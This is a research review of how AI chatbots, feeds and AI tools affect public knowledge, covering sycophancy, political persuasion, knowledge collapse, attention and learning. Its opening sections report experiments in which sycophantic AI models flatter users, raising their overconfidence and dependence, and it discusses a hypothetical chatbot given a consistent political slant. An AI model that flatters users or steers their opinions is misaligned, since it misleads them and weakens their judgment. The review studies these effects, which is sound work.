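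A user trying to work out a rule might be shown three examples that fit her guess. If she thinks her guess and a broader rule are equally likely, and believes only one in four examples of the broader rule would fit her guess by chance, the three examples raise the odds that her guess is right to 64 to 1. But the model chose them because they fit, so they aren't evidence for her guess and the odds should still be even. In an experiment, people working with GPT's default behaviour became 5.4 points more confident over the course of the task, a small effect of about 0.24 standard deviations.

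Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and four colleagues found a similar problem with opinions, summarised in the title of their 2025 paper, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Overconfidence harms knowledge even when an opinion is right, because a person who is too sure of it has less reason to check it.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested judgments about personal conflicts in two experiments with 1,604 people. In one experiment, participants recalled a real dispute and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of an AI. The first version took their side about as often as commercial models do, and the second agreed less readily. People who talked to the sycophantic version were less willing to repair the relationship, but they trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again. This gives some support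 to Brady and Finkel's argument that companies have a commercial reason to flatter users, although the study is about personal disputes, not public affairs.

Luettgau and colleagues, however, found no such harm when they told GPT-4o to support whatever users already believed. In a separate experiment with 1,711 people, this version had much the same effect on participants' political knowledge and opinions as the standard version. Perhaps people researching a factual question learn the facts even from a flattering source.

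The study could also have missed the effect of flattery, because it compared averages. If a sycophantic model moved half the participants a point left and the other half a point right, the average would stay the same while everyone became more extreme. The researchers also measured extremism, but they counted only people who crossed the middle of the scale, so they would have missed someone who went from agreeing with a statement to agreeing strongly.

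There is less evidence about how flattery from newer models affects beliefs. The 2026 experiments with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 tested deliberate persuasion. *Pander Score* (2026) proposes a continuous measure of how far a model defers to its user, which could help researchers compare new releases. They would still need experiments to learn how that deference affects people.

### From one conversation to a whole population

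Most of these experiments paid people to talk about a subject the researchers chose. Outside an experiment, people can ignore a political chatbot or leave when it disagrees with them. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seeking information, writing and working with documents made up 89.5% of what users asked for in political conversations. These requests, such as asking for help with a letter to a tax office, are not necessarily invitations to debate.

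In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran advertisements on Meta's platforms offering $1 for a conversation with a chatbot about a political issue. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages. In their survey experiments, a chatbot and a video of a person were equally persuasive. Both raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower college fees, by about 13 percentage points at first, with about 5 points remaining a month later.

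Researchers estimate that persuading one voter costs $48–74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. But they assume that chatbots are as persuasive in ordinary life as in the survey, and that advertisements are only 1% as persuasive as in the survey. The median expert they consulted estimated 14% for advertisements, which would lower the cost of advertising to about $7 per voter persuaded. Chatbots may have improved since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven newer models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements once people were talking to them, though being more persuasive doesn't make people more likely to start a conversation.

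A rough formula combines these factors:

population effect = share of people reached × effect per conversation × share of effect remaining × net direction

Net direction is the share of conversations that push one way minus the share that push the other. If 60% of conversations favour a policy and 40% oppose it, the net direction is 0.2. The table below uses an effect of 12.9 points per conversation, which Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2026 among people they later contacted again. After five to ten months, 1.9 points remained, or about 15%. The table assumes that 40% remains after a month, close to the 36–42% in their 2025 study.

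| Scenario | Immediately | After one month | After 5–10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% reached, all pushed one way | 0.1 points | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 13% reached, all pushed one way | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 13% reached, split 60–40 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 50% reached, all pushed one way | 6.5 | 2.6 | 0.95 |

The first row uses the response to the Meta advertisement. The 13% is the share of eligible UK voters who used chatbots for political information around the 2024 election, according to Luettgau and colleagues. The last row is for a hypothetical popular chatbot whose owner has given it a consistent political slant. These figures are probably too high for ordinary use, because the experiments used long conversations with models set up to persuade.

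A campaign that has to find its own audience would therefore change average opinion very little, though 0.05 points could still decide an extremely close election. A company that already has an audience could have a much larger effect.

Repeated conversations could make the effect larger. If someone has one persuasive conversation a month, each adds the full 12.9 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives to the next month, the shift just before each new conversation would level off at about 8.6 points. But hearing the same arguments again probably adds less each time. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the questions researchers still need to test.

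The formula measures changes in opinion, and opposing campaigns can cancel out each other's effect on opinion without cancelling out each other's errors. If two rival campaigns reach the same number of people with equally persuasive chatbots, average opinion stays the same. But if 30% of each chatbot's claims are inaccurate, both audiences may come away with false beliefs.

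## Whether reliance on AI depletes shared knowledge

Somebody has to find things out before a chatbot can pass them on. Programmers post bug fixes, reporters sit through council meetings, and volunteers update encyclopedia articles. If AI answers give people less reason to do this work, each person could make better decisions today while shared knowledge declines. This concern applies even when the answers are accurate and free of flattery, and it grows as they improve.

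### How good advice could shrink the common stock

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model this worry mathematically. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which is useful to everyone, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, which concerns a single case, such as one patient's symptoms. Learning produces both at once. A doctor who diagnoses a difficult case also adds a little to medical knowledge, but her reward comes almost entirely from helping the patient.

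The stock of general knowledge changes from one period to the next like this:

X(next) = 1 / [Σ² + 1/(X + λIe)]

X is the stock of shared knowledge, measured by how precisely people know the shared facts. Four other variables determine how it changes: e is the effort each person puts into learning, I is how widely people pool what they learn, λ is how much a unit of effort teaches the public, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. Each period, effort adds λIe to the stock, and then some of the stock goes out of date as the world changes.

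Suppose Σ² is 0.1. If λIe stays at 2, the stock settles at about 3.58, the level at which each period's learning exactly replaces what goes out of date. If λIe then drops to 1, the stock falls to 3.14 after one period and eventually settles at 2.70. In the model, a guess about the shared facts is right if it falls within one unit of the truth, so the chance of guessing right can be calculated from the stock.

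| λIe | Stock where it settles | Chance of guessing right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 94% |
| 1 | 2.70 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 1.32 | 75% |

A 90% cut in effort therefore substantially reduces the stock of shared knowledge, but the stock levels off well above zero. Knowledge collapses only if effort keeps falling as the stock falls.

In the model, AI advises each person on their own case. Suppose a patient could raise her chance of choosing the right treatment from 50% to 80% by studying her illness for a month. If an AI adviser already gets her to 78%, the same month of study might take her to 85%. Studying now adds 7 percentage points instead of 30, so she sensibly studies less. She loses little, but other patients never read what she would have posted on a forum.

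The fall in general knowledge then reduces effort further, because studying your own case is less rewarding when there is less general knowledge to combine it with. For example, knowing your own symptoms in detail is of little use if nobody understands the disease. Whether this turns into a spiral depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how strongly effort responds to its reward. With an elasticity of 4, a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third.

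Acemoglu and colleagues show that the threshold is 4. When the stock of shared knowledge is very small, little of it can go out of date, so halving the stock cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. The table starts from a small stock that people are just managing to maintain.

| Stock | Effort needed to maintain it | Effort people make (elasticity 2) | Effort people make (elasticity 6) |
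|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Half | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| A quarter | 6% | 25% | 1.6% |

With an elasticity of 2, people make more effort than is needed to maintain the smaller stock of knowledge, so the stock recovers. If the elasticity is 6, they make too little effort and the stock keeps shrinking toward zero. A society where effort is this elastic can keep a large stock if it starts with enough knowledge, but more accurate advice raises the amount it needs to start with, and beyond a certain accuracy the stock shrinks toward zero regardless of its initial size.

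Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, complain that popular summaries turned this result into a guarantee that AI will destroy human knowledge. They stress that the result depends on elastic effort, and they are right about sudden collapse. But with less elastic effort, the stock of knowledge in the model still declines as advice improves and approaches zero as advice becomes perfect. Nobody has measured the elasticity. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to be low among doctors and engineers, whose licences and reputations depend on their skill, and higher where people learn only to get a task done.

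The threshold for collapse also changes if public contributions fall faster than private effort. In one of the paper's extensions, if a 1% fall in effort cuts contributions by 2%, an elasticity above 2 is enough for collapse. Contributions could plausibly fall faster than effort when a programmer still works on a bug but no longer writes up the solution.

In the model, society could be better off with less accurate AI advice. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary by the paper's publisher, describes a temporary moratorium on personalised AI advice to rebuild the stock of shared knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi reply that no company has a reason to make its own product worse and that governments would struggle to verify a cap across borders. A regulator would also have little room for error, because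 in very large communities where collapse is possible, the model's formulas put the best accuracy at more than 80% of the level that triggers collapse. Better pooling of what people learn is a safer remedy, since in the model it always makes people better off.

### What could stop a collapse

In the model, everyone is alike and nobody has the job of looking after general knowledge. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that this omission produces the trap. The essay draws on the anthropological theory that humans evolved long lives partly because women past childbearing age helped provide for the young. Societies likewise have experienced people who teach, edit, set standards and correct mistakes, and they still have reason to do so when beginners get better advice. In the example above, if such people supplied 0.2 of λIe even when everyone else stopped learning, the stock of general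 knowledge could not settle below 1.32.

This objection rebuts the prediction that shared knowledge will fall to zero. But somebody has to pay the experts who maintain that knowledge, and they all started as beginners. If junior programmers and doctors stop working through hard cases, there will be fewer experts to maintain it thirty years later. The minimum level of knowledge that Robbins describes would then fall, though more slowly than the model predicts.

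AI can also discover general knowledge, which the basic model assumes it cannot do. Kallel and El Louadi call this the model's most vulnerable assumption, citing AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures. Mathematics now provides stronger examples. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a computer checked the proof.

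Acemoglu and colleagues address this in an extension on synthetic data, which AI generates without human effort. They add a fixed amount to λIe each period, so the stock can no longer fall to zero. If AI supplied 2 a period in the example, the stock would settle at 3.58 even if people learned nothing. More accurate personal advice still lowers the stock, but only because they hold AI's discoveries constant while its advice improves. In reality, the same advances may improve both. In another extension, AI pools human knowledge more effectively as it becomes more accurate, and the stock again stays above zero if pooling improves fast enough.

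Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a computer can check a proof. No such check exists for what a council decided last night or whether a new drug is causing rashes in one town. Somebody has to investigate, so the depletion of shared knowledge described in the model remains a more serious concern for news than for theorems.

Even in mathematics, AI may be displacing the people who would have made later discoveries. *The two spheres of knowledge production* (Pearce, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that "suddenly we’re running out of good problems to assign to people". Mathematicians used to share problems to train students, but Tao says they now hesitate because someone using AI may solve a problem before a student can learn from it. One source of human effort is disappearing while the stock of theorems grows quickly, and for now the growth is surely the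 larger effect.

Another assumption in the model is that personal advice is worthless without general knowledge. This fits a doctor who can see a patient's symptoms but doesn't understand the disease, but not a patient who gets better by taking the right pill on an AI's advice without knowing any pharmacology. If context-specific knowledge has some value by itself, people still have a reason to learn when the stock of general knowledge is zero. Their learning then adds to the stock, so it can't stay at zero. Without this assumption, large losses would still be possible, but not the complete collapse in the paper's title.

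### Fewer questions, edits and visits

The best evidence that AI reduces public contributions comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. These included Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then less capable at mathematics. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other sites. An earlier version, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), estimated a 16% fall in weekly posts.

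The comparison controls for trends that affected all the sites, but not for problems specific to Stack Overflow. However, the fall was larger for the most widely used programming languages, for which ChatGPT had the most training data, and a general loss of interest in the site would not explain that difference.

In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found that activity fell on Stack Overflow, in both visits and questions, but not in developer communities on Reddit up to March 2023. They suggest that social ties protected Reddit. People who visit a site for company as well as answers have less reason to leave when a chatbot can answer their questions, which fits Kallel and El Louadi's expectation that elasticity varies.

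Wikipedia shows a milder version of the pattern. *Wikipedia contributions in the wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius et al., 2025) reports that, among popular and fairly new articles, views and edits fell more for those that resembled what ChatGPT could write than for those that did not. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views over the previous few months were about 8% lower than a year earlier. It blamed AI answers and a shift to social media, and warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors.

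News publishers depend on visits for advertising and subscription revenue. The Pew Research Center followed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. On Google results pages with an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits and a link inside the summary in 1%. On pages without a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. Google may show summaries mostly for questions that need no further reading, which would exaggerate the difference. A randomised experiment cited by Xu and colleagues avoids this problem, and clicks in it fell by 38%.

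Google searches sent about a third less traffic to news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to Chartbeat, a company that measures publishers' audiences. The Reuters Institute published the figures in January 2026. AI summaries probably explain part of the decline, but people were also getting more of their news from video and social media.

### Whether lost activity is lost knowledge

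A question that repeats an old one adds nothing to shared knowledge, so if 60% of the questions on a site are repeats, a 25% fall in activity could consist entirely of repeats without reducing that knowledge. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' results are evidence against this. If only poor or repetitive posts had disappeared, the average quality of the remaining posts should have risen, but users' ratings of posts did not change significantly. Experienced contributors also cut back about as much as newer ones.

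The missing knowledge may have moved rather than disappeared. A programmer who solves a problem with a chatbot might record the solution in her company's internal notes, and the AI company might use the conversation to train its next model. Kallel and El Louadi point out that activity on a public site doesn't show whether knowledge has moved or been lost. Even if it has moved, the public has partly lost it, because anyone can read a Stack Overflow answer, see who objected to it and post a correction, which nobody outside the company can do with a private chat.

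Someone who gets a fact from an accurate AI summary of a Wikipedia article learns the same fact as someone who reads the article, and the article is still there. Harm comes later, if the loss of readers leads to fewer editors or reporters. This is the most worrying route because it affects the people whose job is to maintain public knowledge, and Robbins relies on them to prevent a collapse. To show that a fall in clicks has reduced reporting, researchers would have to count the stories that newsrooms stopped covering and separate the effect of AI from that of a long decline in advertising income.

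Kallel and El Louadi think the theory's most telling prediction is that AI answers will eventually get worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. There is little sign of this so far. Google's AI Overviews answered more short factual questions correctly in February 2026 than in October 2025. But a model can rely on old contributions for years when answering questions about long-settled facts, so a fairer test would use questions about things people have only recently had to find out, such as bugs in new software or local council decisions.

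### When answers become more alike

Knowledge can also narrow while the amount of text grows. Language models favour common answers, so less common ideas may fade from view. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, simulates this with 25 people who try to learn about a spread of ideas shaped like a bell curve, with familiar ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails:

1. Each person can learn at full cost from the whole spread, learn at a discount from AI, or not learn at all. AI covers only the ideas within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle.
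2. The public's picture of the spread comes from the 100 most recent things that people have learned.
3. People earn more for learning that brings this picture closer to the truth, and they use past rewards to decide which method to choose next.
4. Every ten rounds a new generation takes the current public picture to be the full range of ideas.

Peterson measures the gap between the public picture and the truth from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 when AI had no discount, 0.22 when it was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was 50% cheaper.

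The size of the effect depends heavily on the cutoff. On a bell curve, a cutoff of 0.75 standard deviations from the middle leaves out about 45% of ideas. When Peterson moved the cutoff to two standard deviations, which leaves out about 5%, the harm was minimal. Without generations in the model, the public loses sight of some rare ideas, but the problem does not get steadily worse. People also correct the problem themselves if they quickly notice that rare ideas have become more rewarding.

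Experiments on writing support the premise that AI makes people's work more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some short-story writers ideas from a language model. Readers rated those stories as more creative and better written, especially those by less creative writers, but the stories were also more similar to one another. Each writer gained while the collection became less varied, much as in the Acemoglu model.

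*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2024) found a similar narrowing in argumentative essays. It occurred with a model trained on human feedback, but not with an earlier model without that training. The sameness came from the model's text, while the parts that people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. This suggests the models did not change how these writers thought, at least within one session.

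The variety of claims matters more for knowledge than the variety of plots. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) gave 27 models many differently worded requests about 155 topics and split the answers into 70 million individual claims. Their score for variety is roughly the number of equally common claims that would produce the same variety. Ten equally common claims score 10, but if one claim makes up 90% of the total and the other nine share the rest equally, the score is only 1.7.

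The variety of models' answers mostly increased from late 2022 to 2025. GPT-5 had the highest variety score of the models, at 2,621, but web pages from a Google search scored 3,110, 18.7% higher. Access to web pages made models' answers more varied, while larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. For five of the eight countries tested, the models' claims matched the English Wikipedia more closely than the local-language Wikipedia.

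The comparison with search overstates the range of claims people see on the web, because it uses up to 40 pages per topic and hardly anyone reads that many. Someone who would have opened only the top result may see a wider range of claims in an AI answer. Wright and colleagues did not check whether the claims were true, so a model that invented facts would score well. For a question with one right answer, such as a voting deadline, readers should want answers that don't vary.

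Uniform answers from AI are a problem when several answers are valid. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, found that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones. Peterson, for example, asked two older models for 100 lists of twenty languages each. They named Italian 508 times and a sign language once, though sign languages have slightly more users worldwide.

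### When models learn from their own output

Models may narrow further as AI-written text becomes part of their training data. Shumailov and colleagues call the resulting damage "model collapse", and its simplest cause is chance. If 1% of documents mention an idea and a model learns from 100 of them, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 mentions it. A second model that learns only from the first one's output then cannot recover the idea. In an example from their work that Peterson reproduces, researchers trained each new generation of a small model on the previous generation's output. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation responded with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

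Companies include human-written text in their training data rather than relying on synthetic text alone. Peterson notes that this can preserve the full range of the original data under some conditions, though in another study small amounts of synthetic data damaged an image model. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that synthetic text can make training more efficient as a supplement but can worsen a model trained on nothing else. The danger is therefore greatest where new human writing is scarce and nobody can check the output.

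A chatbot's answers can become less varied without retraining if it searches the web and retrieves its own earlier answers. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates this and points to a version that AI-text detectors would miss. For example, a journalist might ask ChatGPT for the best films of all time and publish its list in her own words. Journalists copied from Google's top results before, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

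But copying may limit itself. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) relates model collapse to Rogers' paradox, an idea from anthropology. When copying is easy, more people copy and fewer check the world for themselves, so the copied information goes out of date. Eventually copiers do no better than people who find things out for themselves, and doing so becomes worthwhile again. Peterson's model contains a similar correction, because neglected ideas become more rewarding to learn. In the Acemoglu model, by contrast, a shortage of general knowledge makes learning less rewarding. Each model could fit different kinds of work. A reporter may benefit from being the only one to cover a town hall, while a medical student gains little from studying a patient if nobody can teach her how the disease works.

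## Whether feeds and AI tools weaken attention and news knowledge

People can also know less about public affairs because they pay less attention to them. Complaints that technology is destroying attention tend to combine three claims: that individuals can no longer concentrate, that the public drops each topic sooner, and that entertainment takes up time people used to spend on news. Each could be true without the others. Someone may concentrate for hours on a video game instead of following the news, and a country may move to a new scandal every two days while its citizens read as much news as ever. Another worry is that people learn less when they use AI tools instead of thinking for themselves.

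### Whether people can concentrate less

*Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025) combined 71 studies of short-video use, with 98,299 participants in total. People who were more engaged with apps such as TikTok tended to do worse on measures of cognition. The correlation was −0.34 for cognition overall, −0.38 for attention and −0.41 for inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse. The link with memory was weak, and there was none with reasoning.

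Only 14 of the 71 studies measured cognition, and all 14 took place in China, according to Elizabeth Nolan Brown's *Study: Short-Form Video Isn't Rotting Your Brain* (2025), a critical article in the magazine *Reason*. Brown also points out that the correlation depends on how researchers measured video use. The last column of the table converts each correlation into a percentage, assuming that both measures follow a bell curve. A value of 50% would mean no relationship.

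| Measure of short-video use | Correlation with cognition | Heavier half of users who would score below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent watching | −0.20 | 56% |
| Addiction | −0.37 | 62% |
| Emotional attachment to the apps | −0.55 | 69% |

Brown argues that if videos damaged the mind, viewing time should matter most. The pattern better fits the explanation that people with poor self-control find it harder to put the phone down. Addiction questionnaires typically ask whether people have tried and failed to cut down, so they partly measure self-control themselves. But people are also bad at estimating how long they spend on their phones, and these errors weaken correlations. If reported and actual viewing time correlated at 0.5, a true correlation of −0.40 would appear as −0.20. In *Taming the endless scroll?*, Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues (2026) reviewed 42 studies of short videos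 and people aged 25 or under. None of the studies used records from the devices, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low in every case.

Short video viewing and poor attention could each cause the other. *From attachment anxiety to short video addiction* describes a vicious cycle in which weak attentional control makes people prone to compulsive viewing, which then weakens it further. Correlations from a single survey can't separate these two effects, and 87% of the studies that Nguyen and colleagues combined were correlational. Only about a tenth accounted for people's other social media use. In one study they describe, heavier users had poorer sustained attention, but when the same researchers ran a longer experiment, watching short videos produced no significant change.

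*Swiping Disrupts Switching* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment that found an immediate effect of watching short videos. Participants alternated between tasks, with a cue before each one telling them which was next. People normally lose less time switching when they have longer to prepare after the cue. This held for participants who had watched a documentary or no video, but those who had just watched short videos gained nothing from the extra time. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and interpret the effect as a temporary disruption of one kind of preparation.

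The best experiment on everyday life tested phones rather than videos. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) recruited 467 people who agreed to block the internet on their phones for two weeks. Calls and texts still worked, and participants could go online with a computer. Half started the block immediately, and the rest started two weeks later. In the first group, average daily screen time fell from 314 minutes to 161.

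Sustained attention, measured with a computer task, improved in each group during its own two weeks of blocking and did not change in the second group while it waited. The average improvement was 0.23 standard deviations of people's individual changes, which Castelo and colleagues compare to being ten years younger. Those changes usually vary less than scores do between people. If scores before and after blocking correlate at 0.7, the gain is about 0.18 standard deviations of the scores themselves.

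Only 119 of the 467 participants kept the internet block on for at least ten of the fourteen days, and 313 completed all three rounds of surveys. Those 119 improved by 0.26. The overall average was 0.23, so the other participants must have improved by about 0.21, even though they blocked the internet for less time or never set up the app. Perhaps a few days of blocking are enough to produce the gain. Or perhaps some of it came from people trying harder on the test because they knew when they were supposed to be blocking the internet and expected to do better.

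Even if the whole effect is real, it can't be attributed to ranking algorithms. The block removed email, games, maps and web browsing along with feeds, and participants could still have scrolled through the same feeds on a laptop. It also reduced the time they spent on a group of activities that included reading the news and watching television and YouTube. Participants could therefore have ended up better able to concentrate but less well informed, though Castelo and colleagues did not test their knowledge of the news.

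Adults' scores on the d2, a standard test of concentration, rose moderately between 1990 and 2021. They should have fallen if phones and feeds had badly damaged concentration across whole populations. *Is there a Flynn effect for attention?* (Andrzejewski, Zeilinger and Pietschnig, 2023) combined results from 21,291 people in 32 countries who took the test, in which people search rows of similar letters for ones with particular marks, against the clock. Children's concentration scores did not clearly change, but PsyPost's *Selective attention scores of adults have been increasing over generations, study finds* reports that children worked faster and made more errors, which the researchers thought might reflect impulsiveness.

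The d2 test takes about five minutes, so it doesn't show whether people would sit through a long article, and the data end just as short videos were becoming popular. The results still make it unlikely that people's ability to concentrate had generally collapsed by 2021. Constant access to the internet probably distracts people somewhat, and those who watch short videos compulsively have weaker attention, though researchers have not established why.

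### Whether public attention moves faster

Public attention can move between topics faster even if nobody's concentration changes. In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019) used a collection of 43 billion tweets to list Twitter's 50 most used hashtags for every hour of the year. A year of these lists has 438,000 places. In 2013, 25,031 different hashtags filled them, for an average of 17.5 hours on the list each. By 2016, 36,703 hashtags filled them, for an average of 11.9 hours.

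Over time, the use of Twitter hashtags also came to rise and fall more steeply from one day to the next, while the peaks stayed about the same height. Phrases in a century of books, ticket sales for four decades of Hollywood films, Google searches and Reddit discussions also began to change faster. Visits to Wikipedia articles and citations of physics papers hardly sped up, perhaps because people go to these for information rather than to follow what is popular.

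To explain the acceleration, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues built a model in which topics compete for a limited supply of attention. A topic grows because people imitate one another, then declines as they get bored with it, which frees attention for others. Two rates matter: how fast people produce content about a topic (r_p) and how fast they consume it (r_c). For a single topic with no rivals, their solution gives

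peak popularity = K × r_p / (2 × r_c)

time spent above half the peak ≈ 3.5 / r_p

where K sets how much attention the topic can hold. If both rates are 0.5 a day, the topic stays above half its peak for about seven days. If both double, the peak is just as high but the topic lasts only three and a half days, and the total attention it receives is halved. In the full version with 300 competing topics, increasing this one shared rate was enough to reproduce the changes on Twitter.

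The model reproduces the trend without a ranking algorithm, so algorithms are not needed to explain it. Hashtags were already turning over faster before Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, and turnover in books and films began accelerating long before feeds existed. Ranking may still have contributed to the acceleration. Twitter used software to choose its trending topics throughout the period, and anything that makes people produce and consume posts faster, including a better recommender, would have the same effect in the model. The Twitter data end in 2016, and none of the other data go beyond 2018, the year of TikTok's global launch.

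Users can discuss one event under a series of different hashtags, so a shorter life for each hashtag could exaggerate how quickly people moved on from the event. But that can't explain the similar trend in film ticket sales.

It is unclear whether faster turnover makes the public less informed. In a statement published by the Bernstein Network, a German neuroscience organisation, the research team says its data support only the claim that collective attention is narrowing, and that the effects on individuals need further study. The team also suspects that acceleration puts pressure on journalists. Faster turnover could plausibly make corrections less effective. If a fact-check takes three days to write and a story now lasts two, most people who saw the original claim will have moved on before the fact-check appears. But someone who hears about ten stories briefly might score better on a news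 quiz than someone who followed five in depth.

### Whether entertainment displaces news

Feeds offer more entertainment than anyone could finish, which can take time away from news. In *News vs. Entertainment* (2005), written before ranked feeds existed, the political scientist Markus Prior described how this kind of choice might affect political knowledge. When American households had only a few television channels, people who preferred entertainment often watched the evening news because little else was on. Cable television and the internet let them avoid it. Prior found that those who did so knew less about politics, while people who liked news used the extra choice to learn more. Average political knowledge can therefore stay the same while the gap between the two groups widens.

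Recent surveys fit that description. In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), Jim Egan, that year's Digital News Report's lead author, says that the most casual news users have grown from 16% of the audience to about a quarter. The keenest, whom the report calls "news lovers", have fallen to 20–25% but are as enthusiastic as ever. Egan says interest in news has dropped by about 15 percentage points over five years, and fewer than half of people now say they are interested.

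Social media and video networks are now a more common source of news than news organisations' own websites and apps in 30 of the 48 markets surveyed. Among people under 24, 52% say these networks are their main way of getting news, compared with about 20% for news sites and apps. Egan calls this a drift rather than a shift because the use of social media for news grew only slightly in 2026, while television news and news sites lost users. If those users had all switched to feeds, the gains should roughly match the losses, so some may have stopped following the news regularly.

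The share of people who say they sometimes or often avoid the news was 42% in 2026, the same as the year before but up from 29% in 2017. Avoidance is as much an attitude as a behaviour, so the rise isn't strong evidence that feeds displace news. Someone who reads three newspapers but skips stories about a war can truthfully say that they sometimes avoid the news. The period also included a pandemic and several wars, and the Reuters Institute thinks the news itself may explain why avoidance jumped in Denmark and Norway in 2026. The figures show that many people find news unpleasant or unrewarding, but not how much feeds contribute to that.

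Feeds could also counter displacement by showing news to people who opened the app for something else, which researchers call incidental exposure. Amsalem and Zoizner's *Do People Learn About Politics on Social Media?* (2023) combined 76 studies of how much people learn from social media, whether they come across news this way or follow it deliberately. Surveys found no evidence that people who used social media more knew more about politics. Experiments found small but statistically significant gains in knowledge.

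Those small gains agree with the experiments in which people who left Facebook came to know slightly less about the news. People who quit for a few weeks lose a source of news and have little time to replace it. The surveys may find no difference because they reflect years of use. Over that time, someone who gets headlines from a feed may cancel a newspaper subscription, so the feed only replaces the news they used to get from the paper. Nobody has followed the same people for long enough to confirm this explanation.

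People might give up other sources because they believe important news will reach them anyway. Gil de Zúñiga, Weeks and Ardèvol-Abreu named this the "news-finds-me" perception in a 2017 study that surveyed the same Americans more than once. People who held the belief used traditional news less and knew less about politics over time. They saw more news on social media, but did not appear to learn from it. Unlike a single survey, repeated surveys let researchers account for what people knew at the start, but they can't rule out that a fading interest in politics caused both the belief and the loss of knowledge.

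The belief is also partly correct. News of an assassination attempt will reach almost anyone with a phone, but news of a change to housing benefit rules may not. Most of the harm could therefore be that people don't know about less dramatic decisions, which a quiz about the week's biggest headlines would miss.

The claim that feeds displace news has the clearest connection to public knowledge of all the claims about attention, because people learn more when more news reaches them in a form they notice. There is good evidence that overall interest in news is falling, but the evidence that recommender systems caused the fall is weak, since cable television had a similar effect without them and a feed can either hide news or deliver it.

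### Whether people learn less when AI does the work

AI tools might reduce knowledge in another way, by removing the effort through which people learn. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, in a study first released in 2024 as *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The students practised mathematics problems in class under one of three conditions and then took an exam without any help:

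| Help during practice | Practice scores, compared with no AI | Exam scores, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 instructed to give hints, using teachers' advice | 127% higher | no clear difference |

Students with the ordinary chatbot often asked it for the answer. They did not realise that they had learned less, which makes the problem hard for them to correct. The hints prevented the harm but did not leave students better prepared for the exam, even though their practice scores rose greatly. GPT-4 also got many of the problems wrong, so some of the damage may have come from its mistakes. Newer models make far fewer mistakes, but their accuracy also makes copying their answers more tempting.

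*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, attracted more publicity with much less data. In it, 54 people wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from the essay they had just handed in, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. That gap is too large to be a fluke even in a small sample, but it is unsurprising because people rarely memorise sentences they did not compose.

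The conclusion that using ChatGPT leaves lasting effects on the brain rests on much weaker evidence. Only 18 people returned for a final session in which they swapped conditions, nine in each direction. The ChatGPT users had shown weaker connections between brain regions while writing, but this may only mean that they were doing less work at the time, rather than that their brains had changed in a lasting way.

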